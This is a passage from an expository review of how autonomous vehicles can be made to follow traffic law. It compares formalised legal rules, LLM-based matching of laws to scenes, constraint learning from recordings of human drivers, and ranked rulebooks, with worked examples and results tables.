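Writing formulas by hand is slow, so several groups have tried using language models for part of the work. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It splits four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of situation. It then builds a taxonomy, a tree of 227 categories for describing a traffic scene, such as "T-junction" or "stop line".

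The system first has to match laws to scenes. For each provision and each category, a language model answers yes or no to whether the provision concerns that category. To teach the model a category, the researchers left the model unchanged and trained a short string of numbers that it processes along with the question. When the car meets a scene, the system retrieves every provision whose categories are all present. The model then sorts the content of those provisions into things the car must do and must not do.

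Jian and colleagues compared this with the same model working alone, a version fine-tuned on the legal material, and two systems that look up relevant text before answering. In the table, precision is the share of the model's chosen categories that were right, and recall is the share of the right categories that it found. F1 combines the two into a score from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the F1 score for the words in the derived requirements, measured against requirements the researchers wrote by hand.

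| Method | Matching: recall | Matching: precision | Matching: F1 | "Must do" F1 | "Must not do" F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 | 0.234 | 0.152 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| Look-up by similar text | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 | 0.364 | 0.321 |
| Look-up through a graph of linked concepts | 0.866 | 0.037 | 0.070 | 0.314 | 0.390 |
| Taxonomy method | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.772 |

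Without help, the model matched provisions to far too many road features. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model tended to add junctions and pedestrian crossings, presumably because these often occur together. It did well on driving-licence exam questions, so it had learned some of the rules, but it failed to identify which ones applied to a given scene. All the methods used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and a much larger one might do better unaided.

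The requirements came from OnSite, a Chinese collection of 5,897 traffic scenarios, which the researchers reduced to 896 distinct combinations of categories. The new method roughly doubled the best competing score for both kinds of requirement. The score measures shared words, so 0.733 does not mean that 73% of the requirements were correct. A requirement to slow to 50 km/h instead of 30 would score almost as well as the correct one but could kill someone. If the model assigns an extra category to a provision, the system will fail to retrieve that provision in scenes that lack the category, and the car will drive as if the law did not exist.

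Jian and colleagues also built a monitor and ran it on 20 self-driving systems from research institutions at a national competition. The cars drove on real roads among simulated vehicles, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. Given the choice of scenarios, the rates are weak evidence about ordinary driving, but they suggest that a monitor based on legal texts can find real faults.

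Manas and colleagues are wary of letting a language model interpret the law while a car is driving, because it may invent rules or misread exceptions. They describe a safer approach in which legal experts write each rule in a restricted form of English, and software converts it into temporal logic the same way every time. This is slower than full automation, but the experts can read what they are approving.

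### What is still missing

Researchers have formalised parts of traffic law, mostly motorway driving and basic junction rules. According to Manas and colleagues, covering even one country's full code and keeping it up to date is still daunting. With a large set of rules, nobody can easily guarantee the result in a rare situation where several obscure ones apply, because there are too many combinations to check. A car also needs a different set of rules when it crosses a border, and there is no standard format yet for machine-readable traffic law.

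Some of the gaps involve everyday driving. The Munich junction rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and police officers' signals, and they assume that the car has a clear view of the junction. Esterle and colleagues leave out lane markings, indicators, breakdowns and poor visibility. For now, a company that said its car followed the law could prove it only for some of its rules.

### Prakken's objections

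More careful work might fill those gaps, but Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher on AI and law, raises more fundamental problems. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, he finds the Dutch traffic code unusually precise by legal standards, because drivers need clear rules to coordinate. He also thinks designers need a formal statement of the law to test a car against, even if the car learned to drive from data. His objections are therefore about how much of the law formulas can capture.

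Some terms in traffic law are vague. Dutch drivers must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping "is not reasonably possible", and they must never endanger or impede traffic. The formalizers reply that a car needs only a cautious threshold for a vague term, not its full meaning. Prakken partly agrees and suggests that governments and industry settle such thresholds together. The Munich version of the German yellow-light rule requires a car to stop if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². Braking at that rate from 50 km/h takes about 24 metres, excluding reaction time, so a car 30 metres from the junction must stop and one 20 metres away may continue.

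This works well for yellow lights but is much less convincing for impeding traffic. Police in California stopped a Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped its speed for safety, but the police held that it was blocking the "normal and reasonable movement of traffic". The Munich motorway study measured such slowness against the permitted or suggested speed. Esterle and colleagues suggest using the average speed of nearby vehicles, which means that how other people drive determines what the law requires of the car. Manas and colleagues describe a monitor that goes further and takes its thresholds for vague rules from statistics of human driving, so the source of its constraints is no longer purely codified.

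A second difficulty is that traffic law contains unwritten exceptions. In Dutch law, the general ban on causing danger overrides any specific rule that would be dangerous to obey. A driver may also pass a red light, with care, if that is the only way to get an injured person to hospital in time. Formalizers respond by writing the exceptions out. Manas and Paschke do this for a car waiting at a red light with an ambulance behind it. Their formula requires the car either to stop before the line or to cross it with a priority vehicle behind.

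The "or" in the formula permits the car to make way but does not oblige it to, because a car that stays where it is satisfies the first half. Manas and Paschke count staying put as a violation, so this is a slip, though one that is easy to correct once someone notices it. They tested only two kinds of exception, in scenarios they had partly edited by hand. Each rule check took about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 38 metres, and they suggest running the checks only when an ambulance or a pedestrian is present. Faster software may solve the timing problem, but no software can list exceptions that its programmers did not foresee. Prakken makes the same point about the logical methods used in his field, which can apply an exception but provide no way to tell when a new one is needed.

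Rules also conflict, but this is the objection formalizers answer best, and Prakken himself supplies most of the answer. Under Dutch law, traffic lights override signs, temporary signs override permanent ones, the lowest of several speed limits applies, and a police officer's instructions override everything else. Software can convert these priorities into explicit exceptions. For example, "keep right" becomes "keep right unless you are in a motorway traffic jam or an officer directs you elsewhere". Engineers can then link each part of the car's behaviour to one complete rule.

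The method fails where the law is unsettled. Traffic on a German motorway has right of way over traffic joining it, but where a lane ends, drivers must take turns merging. Esterle and colleagues found that the code does not make either rule an exception to the other. If two cars collide while merging, courts often divide the blame. An engineer who writes a formula for merging therefore has to choose which rule takes priority, because the legislature has not.

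Prakken's last objection is that many rules are written for human readers. Drivers must not cut through a funeral procession, must give way to people who walk with difficulty, and must follow an officer's gestures. A Dutch court remarked that cyclists without lights are not unusual in Amsterdam at night, which implies that drivers there should expect them. The formalizers can reply that traffic law almost always governs a driver's behaviour rather than thoughts, so the car needs a predicate such as "officer signals stop" and sensors good enough to detect when it is true.

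That moves the difficulty from the law to the car's perception. Wan and colleagues concede that a compliance check in a real car is only as accurate as the perception software that feeds it. Prakken cites a report that Google's cars at the time detected pedestrians as moving columns of pixels and could not have spotted an officer waving at the car. Recognition has improved since then, but the failures to give way at the Chinese competition suggest that a car can recognise an object without recognising its legal status.

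Prakken also thinks the law should guide a car without governing it completely. People accept some illegal driving, such as going slightly over the limit in a line of cars that are all doing so. A formula can measure the breach, but it includes the reason for allowing it only if someone has written that reason in.

### Strict compliance and traffic flow

One practical worry is that a law-abiding car would obstruct traffic. If it kept a safe gap on a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into the space, and the car would repeatedly fall back. Althoff and Lösch tested this in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow* (2016), using recordings of 6,101 vehicles on US Highway 101 and 2,442 on Lankershim Boulevard. They kept every vehicle in its recorded position and checked whether the gap would have been safe if the vehicle had been automated.

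Althoff and Lösch assumed that all vehicles can brake equally hard, at 8 m/s², so for two cars at the same speed the safe gap is the distance the second car covers before it starts to brake. They allowed human drivers 2 seconds, including the time they take to press the pedal fully, and machines 0.3 seconds. At 108 km/h, the safe gap is therefore 60 metres for a human driver and 9 metres for a machine.

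| Share of gaps that were too short | US Highway 101 | Lankershim Boulevard |
|---|---|---|
| Following in lane, human reaction | 61% | 52% |
| Following in lane, machine reaction | 1% | 3% |
| Just after another car moved in, human reaction | 79% | 48% |
| Just after another car moved in, machine reaction | 14% | 11% |

Althoff and Lösch conclude that automated cars could keep a safe distance and still fit in with existing traffic. They had no published measurements of how quickly automated cars react, so they assumed 0.3 seconds based on their own experience, but the result barely changes at 0.2 or 0.4 seconds. They also assumed that the car tracks every vehicle around it without significant extra delay. The result depends even more on equal braking, because a car with weaker brakes than the one ahead needs a much longer gap.

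More than a third of vehicles in the Munich motorway study failed with the same reaction time, but a vehicle failed there if it broke the rule even once, whereas Althoff and Lösch counted every vehicle at every moment. An autonomous vehicle that copied German drivers' gaps might be safe nearly all the time and still break the rule on many journeys. To comply, it would have to drop back now and then, which is a small drawback.

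The argument depends on how the law states the duty to keep a distance. The Vienna Convention, the treaty behind many national codes, and the German statute both require only a gap long enough to avoid a collision. A fast-reacting machine can satisfy that at 9 metres. The German rule of thumb is 54 metres at the same speed, regardless of reaction time. In heavy traffic, a car held to that figure would leave a gap that other drivers move into. Fast reactions also do not help with most other rules. For example, a car that stands for three seconds at an empty junction delays the driver behind it by three seconds.

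## The case for learning from real drivers

Human drivers deal every day with trams, hand gestures and awkward merges that researchers have not yet expressed in formulas. Some engineers therefore want to take a car's limits from recordings of these drivers instead of from traffic law. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that people keep to constraints "too numerous and complex to be specified completely," and that it is far easier to collect demonstrations from expert drivers in different road and weather conditions. Ashok Elluswamy gave much the same reason for Tesla's move away from explicit code.

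In *How To Not Drive*, Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021), who worked at Huawei, say that when engineers write a planner's limits by hand, the planner needs many hand-tuned rules, tends to be overly cautious, and needs more adjustment whenever a new kind of situation turns up. One of their examples is the gap a car leaves when it passes a parked vehicle. A fixed gap works on most streets, but it can leave the planner with no permitted path on a narrow one, where a human driver would slow down and squeeze through.

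Rezaee and Yadmellat also argue that a car should behave like a human so that passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can predict it. This supports copying customs that coordinate traffic, but not copying drivers who speed on an empty road at night, where nobody else on the road has to predict the car.

Another argument is that recordings cover situations that lawmakers didn't think of. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that drivers set themselves an unstated speed limit and minimum gap, which depend on traffic, weather, the rules of the road and social norms. For example, they keep further back from lorries and slow down on crowded roads. A legislature would have to write a huge number of rules to cover every combination of these conditions, but a large collection of recordings contains many of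 the combinations.

### Copying what drivers did

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Developers cut the recordings into pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* and the action *a* that the driver took. A network π predicts an action for each situation, and training adjusts it to make the total error small, for instance by minimising

Σ (π(s) − a)²

If the driver steered 2 degrees to the left and the network predicted 5, that pair adds 9 to the total. The formula has no term for whether the driver's action was lawful or wise.

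Minimising squared error also averages the behaviour of drivers who act differently. If half of them stop at a stop sign and half roll through at 2 metres per second, the prediction with the smallest error is 1 metre per second, which no driver chose. A developer can avoid this by training the network to give a probability for each possible action, but the system then has to choose between stopping and rolling, and the recordings do not show which it should do.

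*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* names two further weaknesses. The first is that small errors build on each other. A cloned driver that drifts slightly towards the kerb is in a situation careful drivers rarely got into, so it has few examples to learn from and is likely to make a larger error next. The second is that cloned behaviour transfers badly to different conditions, such as driving a loaded van that takes longer to stop.

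According to Rezaee and Yadmellat, the main drawback of end-to-end imitation is that it requires a company to replace much of its existing software with a system that is hard to interpret. They propose learning only the constraints and passing them to an ordinary planner. Engineers can then change how much weight the planner gives to comfort without retraining anything.

### Inferring what drivers avoided

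Inverse constraint learning starts from an assumption about what drivers want, such as arriving quickly. The algorithm computes how someone with that aim would drive if nothing were forbidden. It compares the result with recordings of real drivers to find options that would serve the aim but that the drivers never took. It then forbids one of these, computes the best remaining way to drive, and repeats the comparison until its driving resembles theirs.

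Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that people usually choose paths with a high reward but do not always choose the best one. The probability of a permitted path is

P(path) = e^R(path) / Z

Here *R* is the path's reward and *Z* is the sum of e^R over all permitted paths. A forbidden path has probability zero. For *N* recorded paths and a set of constraints *C*, the probability of the whole collection is

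P(recordings, given C) = e^(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / Z(C)^N

as long as *C* forbids none of the recorded paths. If it forbids even one, the probability is zero. The top of the fraction is the same whatever *C* is, so the best constraints are those that make *Z* smallest. They rule out as many tempting paths as possible without ruling out anything a recorded driver did.

Suppose there are three ways to drive down a street, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

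| Path | Reward | e^R | Probability if nothing is forbidden | Probability if the fast path is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 7.39 | 67% | 0% |
| Medium | 1 | 2.72 | 24% | 73% |
| Slow | 0 | 1.00 | 9% | 27% |

Of ten recorded drivers, seven take the medium path, three the slow one and none the fast one. Forbidding the fast path reduces *Z* from 11.11 to 3.72, which makes these recordings about 57,000 times as likely. The algorithm therefore infers that something prevents drivers from going fast. If the slow path had been the unused one, forbidding it would have made the recordings only 2.6 times as likely, because few drivers would have chosen it anyway.

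The method can therefore find only limits that drivers had some reason to break. Scobee and Sastry saw this in a simulated grid of 81 squares, where travellers crossed from one bottom corner to the other. Their algorithm missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone heading for the goal would have moved that way. Similarly, recordings in which nobody reverses along a motorway are weak evidence of a rule against it.

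The trivial way to make *Z* as small as possible is to forbid everything that does not appear in the recordings, but then the car can only repeat what it has seen. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability, and stopping when another would barely improve the fit. They tested this on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle from their paths, but also marked three squares of clear floor as forbidden.

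Rezaee and Yadmellat adapted the approach to driving, using recordings of US Highway 101. Their planner generates 91 candidate paths by combining seven positions across the road with 13 speeds. It discards those that the current constraint forbids and picks the best remaining path. If that path looks unlike anything in the recordings, they label it "forbidden" and label the path the human took "permitted". A neural network learns to distinguish the two, and the process repeats.

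With the finished constraint, 0.5% of the planner's paths led to a collision and 0.3% left the road. In another 1.6% of cases the planner found no permitted path, which is the fault Rezaee and Yadmellat had criticised in hand-written limits. The test was also fairly easy, because it covered one short plan at a time and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

### Telling a preference from a prohibition

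These methods need to know the reward in advance, because a person may avoid something either because they dislike it or because it is forbidden. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) say it is difficult to tell whether demonstrated behaviour is "obeying a constraint, or maximizing a reward, or doing both." They assume that the reward is known and learn only the constraint.

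The difference matters once conditions change, as an example adapted from the survey shows. Suppose a shortcut past a school is worth 10 to a driver and the main road is worth 9, yet every recorded driver takes the main road. The shortcut may be forbidden, or drivers may dislike using it enough to reduce its value by 1.5, to 8.5. Both explanations fit the recordings perfectly.

Now suppose roadworks reduce the value of the main road to 8. A car that learned a prohibition stays on the main road, while a car that learned a penalty takes the shortcut, which it values at 8.5. If drivers avoid the street because of children, the prohibition is safer. If they only dislike its speed bumps, the prohibition keeps the car in a queue unnecessarily.

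An algorithm that assumes everyone wants to drive as fast as possible would make the same mistake about speed. On British single carriageways, most drivers choose to stay well below the limit, and the algorithm would conclude that something forbids higher speeds.

### A 30 mph street with 100 drivers

Even if the researcher is right about what drivers want, the recordings do not determine a single limit. On a hypothetical street with a 30 mph limit, 57 of 100 drivers travel at 28 mph, 38 at 34 mph and 5 at 42 mph. The share over the limit, 43%, matches that on real British roads of this kind.

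| How to set the car's limit | Limit | Recorded drivers above it |
|---|---|---|
| Permit everything that any driver did | 42 mph | 0 |
| Use the 95th percentile | 34 mph | 5 |
| Use the average speed | 31 mph | 43 |
| Follow the law | 30 mph | 43 |
| Discard the unlawful drivers, then permit everything the rest did | 28 mph | 43 |

The first row comes from Scobee and Sastry's formula, which cannot forbid any recorded path, so a single driver at 60 mph would raise the limit to 60. The last row shows that filtering the data by the law does not reproduce the law. The fastest lawful driver in the example went 28 mph, so the tightest limit that fits the lawful drivers is 28.

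Gaurav and colleagues use soft constraints, which have to hold only on average. In their example, a robot may use three units of energy per trip. Under a soft constraint, it can use four on one trip if it uses less on others. Soft constraints tolerate a few bad drivers in the demonstrations better than constraints that every demonstration must satisfy. But a car that meets a speed limit on average breaks it some of the time, and driving more slowly at other times is not a legal defence to speeding.

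Choosing between 34 and 42 mph requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. A car at 42 mph has nearly twice the energy and braking distance of one at 30. The recordings show that five drivers accepted this risk, but not whether the people on the pavement would. Using the 95th percentile is also a judgement, because it treats 38 unlawful drivers as acceptable and five as reckless.

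Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues do let the user make one such choice. Their algorithm takes a confidence level, say 90%, and looks for a constraint that has that probability of being at least as strict as the true one. The learned constraint is very strict when there are few demonstrations and can loosen as more arrive. The algorithm can also report that it needs more data. This helps when there is a single true limit to find, but the drivers on the imaginary street disagree, and more data would not reduce their three speeds to one.

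### A benchmark with known answers

An algorithm that infers limits from ordinary drivers is hard to grade, because nobody knows which limits those drivers were respecting. Liu and colleagues therefore chose the limits themselves in their 2022 benchmark, setting a speed limit of 40 metres per second in one test and a distance limit of 20 metres in another. The highD recordings of German drivers supplied only the background traffic. The researchers trained artificial drivers to respect these limits, kept only the drives without a violation, and gave them to four algorithms as demonstrations. The benchmark therefore tests whether an algorithm can recover a limit from artificial drivers that obey it in realistic traffic, but it does not show what German drivers consider acceptable.

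In the table, reward is what the car earned for good driving before it broke the limit, so higher is better.

| Algorithm | Runs that broke the speed limit | Reward, speed test | Runs that broke the minimum gap | Reward, gap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty learned by adversarial training | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Classifier separating demonstrations from other driving | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
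| Maximum likelihood, extended to continuous speeds and positions | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Range of possible constraints instead of a single estimate | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The method with the fewest violations drove so badly that its record is of little practical use. Liu and colleagues' own method, in the last row, broke the speed limit in about a quarter of runs, although every demonstration had stayed within it. These are early results, and later methods may well do better. But the survey two years later found that researchers had still tested such methods mostly in simulation.

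Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when some demonstrators break the limit, using a simulated running robot instead of a car. They included violations in 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations. As the share rose, the algorithms broke the limit more often. The maximum-likelihood method was affected least, but its performance still dropped sharply at 80%. Real traffic can contain violations on this scale, as the Munich motorway study showed.

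### Learned rules that people can read

A neural network can enforce a limit without anyone being able to see what the limit is. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) describes a method meant to produce limits that a person can check. The method looks for the ranges in which recorded measurements cluster and joins these into box-shaped regions of normal driving. Everything outside the boxes counts as a violation, so the limits can be written as a list of conditions joined by "and" and "or".

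The researchers shorten the list of rules by training a car to drive under them and dropping any rule that the car breaks in fewer than one in a thousand checks during training. As in the work of Scobee and Sastry, a rule that the car has no incentive to break explains little about why drivers behave as they do.

The method learned from the highD recordings to keep the car's speed between 20.67 and 47.47 metres per second, or about 74 to 171 km/h, and to stay at least 18.83 metres from the cars ahead and behind. Anyone who reads these rules can see their flaws. The minimum speed would make it a violation to slow down for a traffic jam. At the maximum speed, the car would cover the minimum gap in only 0.4 seconds.

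Another learned rule treats staying in the right-hand lane as a violation when the lane to the left is empty far ahead and behind. Baert and colleagues call this debatable because it makes the car prefer the middle or left lane. It also contradicts the German duty to keep right. The rule may just reflect how rarely the left lane was empty in the recordings. Because the method produces explicit rules, an engineer can find this one and delete it.

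Cars trained under the learned rules collided and left the road less often than cars trained with a hand-designed penalty for either, so learned rules can evidently be useful even with these flaws.

Constraints learned in one setting may not be useful in another, however. Baert and colleagues transferred constraints between two tasks for a simulated robot, reaching a goal and pushing a box to a goal. Constraints learned from the reaching task were too loose for box-pushing and led to about twice as many violations as constraints learned from box-pushing. Constraints learned from box-pushing were so strict for the reaching task that the robot earned almost no reward. A company that learns constraints from motorway driving should expect similar trouble when it applies them in a town centre.

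### DRIVE

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, combine a learned constraint with a planner and report a violation rate of 0.0%. They describe a car's state by its position, speed, acceleration and surroundings, and learn how plausible each step from one state to the next would be for a human driver:

p(next state, given the current state) ∝ e^(−φ)

The function φ is never negative, and it should be near zero for steps that human drivers take and large for steps they avoid. Training adjusts φ to make the recorded steps as probable as possible. The planner then searches for a quick route on which φ never exceeds 0.05. This limit, the soft constraint, is meant to capture obstacles, comfort and habits that are hard to write down.

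Geng and colleagues trained the system on 80% of one inD recording, which contains 384 vehicle paths at a German junction. They tested it on the remaining 20%, a second inD recording, highD, and rounD, a collection of drone recordings of roundabouts. The table shows how often the planner broke each constraint.

| Constraint | First inD recording | Second inD recording | Roundabouts | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
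| Learned soft constraint | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Speed | 3.92% | 5.84% | 3.34% | 3.62% |
| Distance, listed as "Collision" | 1.18% | 3.31% | 4.70% | 4.58% |

The zeros in the first row show only that the planner stayed within a limit the system had learned for itself. That limit may not match what human drivers respect, since the score would be just as good if φ were too lenient. On the first inD recording, all three rival methods also scored 0.00%, and two of them had slightly lower violation rates overall.

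The training formula raises a further doubt. In Scobee and Sastry's work, *Z* depends on the constraints, which makes the method prefer some constraints to others. Geng and colleagues write the matching term as a constant. Taken literally, this makes φ = 0 everywhere the best possible answer, which permits everything. The trained system evidently did not learn this, since their maps show forbidden areas gradually lining up with real obstacles. But a score of zero violations does not show that a constraint is good, because an empty constraint would get the same score.

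In DRIVE, Geng and colleagues set the limits that matter most for safety by hand instead of learning them from drivers. They chose a maximum speed of 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) and a minimum gap of 10 metres, which is about 0.7 seconds at that speed. The same speed limit would be far too low for a motorway, where lorries travel at 80 km/h. DRIVE is therefore better evidence for learning smoothness and style from drivers than for learning how fast to go.

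### Copied lawbreaking, and which drivers to copy

The most obvious objection is that a system trained on lawbreakers will break the law. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that unintentional mistakes would cause a similar problem, because their method would learn different constraints from poor demonstrations, under which the poor driving counts as the best possible. If drivers habitually stopped half a metre past the line, for example, the system would learn to treat that as correct.

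Supporters of learning from drivers can reply that a car need not copy every driver. The simplest filter deletes every recording in which a driver breaks a rule. This works only for the parts of traffic law that someone has already formalised so that a computer can check them. It also throws away most of the data if drivers are like those in the Munich motorway study. And it deletes useful examples, such as a driver carefully crossing a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry. A car trained on the remaining recordings would have no example of how to do that safely.

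A developer could instead select careful drivers and keep everything they do, including their sensible departures from the law. Test fleets with employees at the wheel already work somewhat like this. Selecting from the general public is harder because crashes are so rare that a clean record may reflect luck as much as good driving.

The survey describes an algorithm that sorts a mixed collection of unlabelled demonstrations into groups, then learns separate constraints for each group. On the imaginary 30 mph street, it might find the three groups of drivers and learn limits of 28, 34 and 42 mph. That would be an improvement on mixing the groups together, but somebody would still have to decide which group's limit the car should follow.

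In another approach from the survey, people rank demonstrations, and the algorithm looks for constraints under which the preferred drives score better than the rest by a set margin. This makes the value judgement explicit, and cyclists and pedestrians could take part in the ranking as well as drivers. It answers the objection better than filtering does, because it doesn't treat the fact that people drive a certain way as proof that they should. But the rankings then supply a judgement that the recordings could not, and a company has to decide whose rankings to use.

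### Enforcement mistaken for a norm

Drivers may respect a limit because they think it is right, because they fear a fine, or because their vehicle cannot go faster. An algorithm given only their paths cannot distinguish these reasons. Scobee and Sastry illustrate their idea of a constraint with a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method treats both limits the same way.

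British lorries have speed limiters, and a developer who mistook their effect for a professional norm would do little harm. Learning from American drivers that 10 mph over the limit is acceptable would be worse, because those drivers keep to that margin partly for fear of a fine. The car would treat the amount of speeding that goes unpunished as the amount that is safe.

Better data can partly answer this. Scobee and Sastry recorded volunteers crossing an empty floor, then looked for what changed when an obstacle appeared. A developer could do the same with a speed camera by comparing traffic before and after it was installed. If drivers slowed down only once the camera was there, they probably feared a fine. The method works where such recordings exist, but few driving habits begin on a known date.

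### Rare events

Recordings of real driving may cover situations that the drafters of traffic law did not foresee, but they contain few examples of rare ones. At an average of 50 km/h, NAVSIM's 120 hours of driving would cover 6,000 kilometres, with about a 0.6% chance of including an emergency that occurs once in a million kilometres.

The car's response then depends on the method. One approach in the survey treats everything outside the range of the demonstrations as unsafe. A car built this way might not mount an empty pavement to let an ambulance through, because nobody in the recordings had done so. Maximum-likelihood methods have the opposite problem, because they permit actions that drivers had no reason to take, even ones that would be disastrous in an emergency.

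Collecting data from many cars is the best answer to the rarity of emergencies. If a million privately owned cars each drove 40 kilometres a day, they would meet an emergency that occurs once every million kilometres about 40 times daily. No committee that drafts traffic law sees that many cases, and Prakken's point that programmers cannot list unforeseen exceptions also favours learning here. But people often react badly in emergencies. They freeze, brake too late or swerve into the next lane, so the rarest recordings may also be the worst ones to copy. Some researchers fill gaps in the data by recombining pieces of recorded paths, but pieces of ordinary driving will not necessarily combine into a good response to a crash.

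### When machines make up much of the traffic

A final objection is that once many cars drive themselves, recordings of traffic would include the driving of earlier autonomous systems, and new systems would learn from it.

Suppose a developer chooses the 95th percentile on the 30 mph street and builds cars that travel at 34 mph there. When these cars make up half the traffic, the share of vehicles over the legal limit rises from 43% to 71.5%, although no human driver has changed speed. The median rises from 28 mph to 34 mph, so a second developer who wants only to match the typical driver would now set its cars to exceed the limit.

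The process can also reduce speeding. If the first developer had chosen 28 mph, the share of vehicles over the limit would have fallen to 21.5%. Either way, one company's decision changes what later companies measure as normal.

Developers can reduce the problem by leaving self-driving cars out of their training data. That is easy with a company's own logs but harder with drone recordings, which may not show who or what is driving. They could also keep using recordings from before self-driving cars were common, but those become dated as habits change. Neither remedy removes the effect of human drivers adapting to the self-driving cars around them, for example by speeding up to match a stream of cars going 34.

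Current methods are poorly suited to predicting such effects. Rezaee and Yadmellat assumed that other vehicles would behave as recorded regardless of what their own car did. That assumption is reasonable for one test car on a busy highway, but it fails when the same software controls half the vehicles on the road. The survey also lists competition between drivers in heavy traffic as an open problem.

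## The case for combining law and practice

Traffic law leaves out many details a planner needs, and recorded drivers break the law too often for a car to copy all of them. Some engineers therefore use both. The law supplies duties that anyone can look up, and recordings supply numbers the law doesn't specify, such as how much room to leave beside a parked van. DRIVE already worked partly this way, since its designers set the speed and distance limits by hand and learned the rest.

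Combined designs differ mainly in what the car does when a written rule conflicts with something else the car should do. A designer can rank the rules, assign penalties for breaking them, or choose a formula and set its parameters from data. A designer can also have a learned system propose actions and a separate program reject the unlawful ones.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method behind the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, owned by the parts maker Aptiv. Each rule is a function that scores every possible path, giving zero to a path that complies and higher numbers to worse violations. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time spent over the limit by the largest excess, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly and as slightly as it can.

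The rulebook ranks these rules. In a fully ranked rulebook, the planner compares two paths on the highest rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. A dictionary works the same way, sorting words by their second letter only when the first is the same. The rulebook doesn't rule out any path completely, so the car always has a least bad option.

Suppose a truck is double-parked on a street with a solid centre line, and the oncoming lane is empty. The car can wait, cross the line to pass with plenty of room, or squeeze past inside its own lane, 40 centimetres from the truck. The rulebook asks for a clearance of one metre. In this version of an example from the paper, 1 marks a broken rule:

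| Option | Blockage: stuck behind an obstacle | Lane keeping: crosses the line | Clearance: too close to the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each option breaks exactly one rule, so the car chooses the option that breaks the lowest-ranked one.

| Order of the rules, highest first | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Blockage, clearance, lane keeping | Crosses the line |
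| Blockage, lane keeping, clearance | Squeezes past |
| Lane keeping, clearance, blockage | Waits |

Under the first order, the planner rejects waiting because it is the only option that leaves the car stuck. It then rejects squeezing past because crossing gives more clearance, so it never compares the two on lane keeping. Under the second order, the planner again rejects waiting, but it then rejects crossing on lane keeping before it compares clearance.

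Censi and colleagues tested the first two orders on a planner for a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle in its lane. Under one order, the planned path crossed the line. Under the other, it stayed in the lane but came too close to the vehicle. The planner could not choose to wait, because both orders rank avoiding blockage highest. A company that wants its car to stay behind the line, however long it has to wait, needs something like the third order.

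A real rulebook would also rank "do not collide" above all three rules, so the autonomous car could not cross while another car was approaching. Under the first order, it would squeeze past instead. A sensible driver would let the other car go by and then cross, but the planner can choose this only if it plans far enough ahead to include both the wait and the crossing.

Censi and colleagues suggest learning the required clearance from data so that the car adapts to the local driving culture. They argue that this can never compromise safety, even with malicious data, because the safety rules stay at the top. That seems too confident. If local drivers pass trucks at 40 centimetres and the car adopts that as its threshold, squeezing past no longer breaks any rule, so the car will do it under all three orders. The choice then depends on recorded driving instead of the ranking, as intended. Anyone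 who steps out from behind the truck also has 60 centimetres less room.

nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals". Rulebooks can also leave some rules unranked. Censi and colleagues prove that a manufacturer can rank these later, merge rules of equal rank, or add new rules at the bottom without reversing any preference that the original rulebook set. A government could therefore publish a short national rulebook and leave the rest to manufacturers. This is a strong argument for the design, because local habits can fill the gaps without overturning the official priorities.

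### Putting a price on breaking the law

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose strict constraints against collisions and costs for breaking traffic law. They argue that people already drive this way, for example when they weigh the time saved by speeding against the chance and cost of a ticket.

The two Stanford engineers start from a cost function for steering:

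J = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the desired path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

The controller picks the steering that makes *J* smallest. A larger C₂ gives gentler steering but lets the car stray further from its path. An engineer can add a similar term, with its own weight, for crossing a line.

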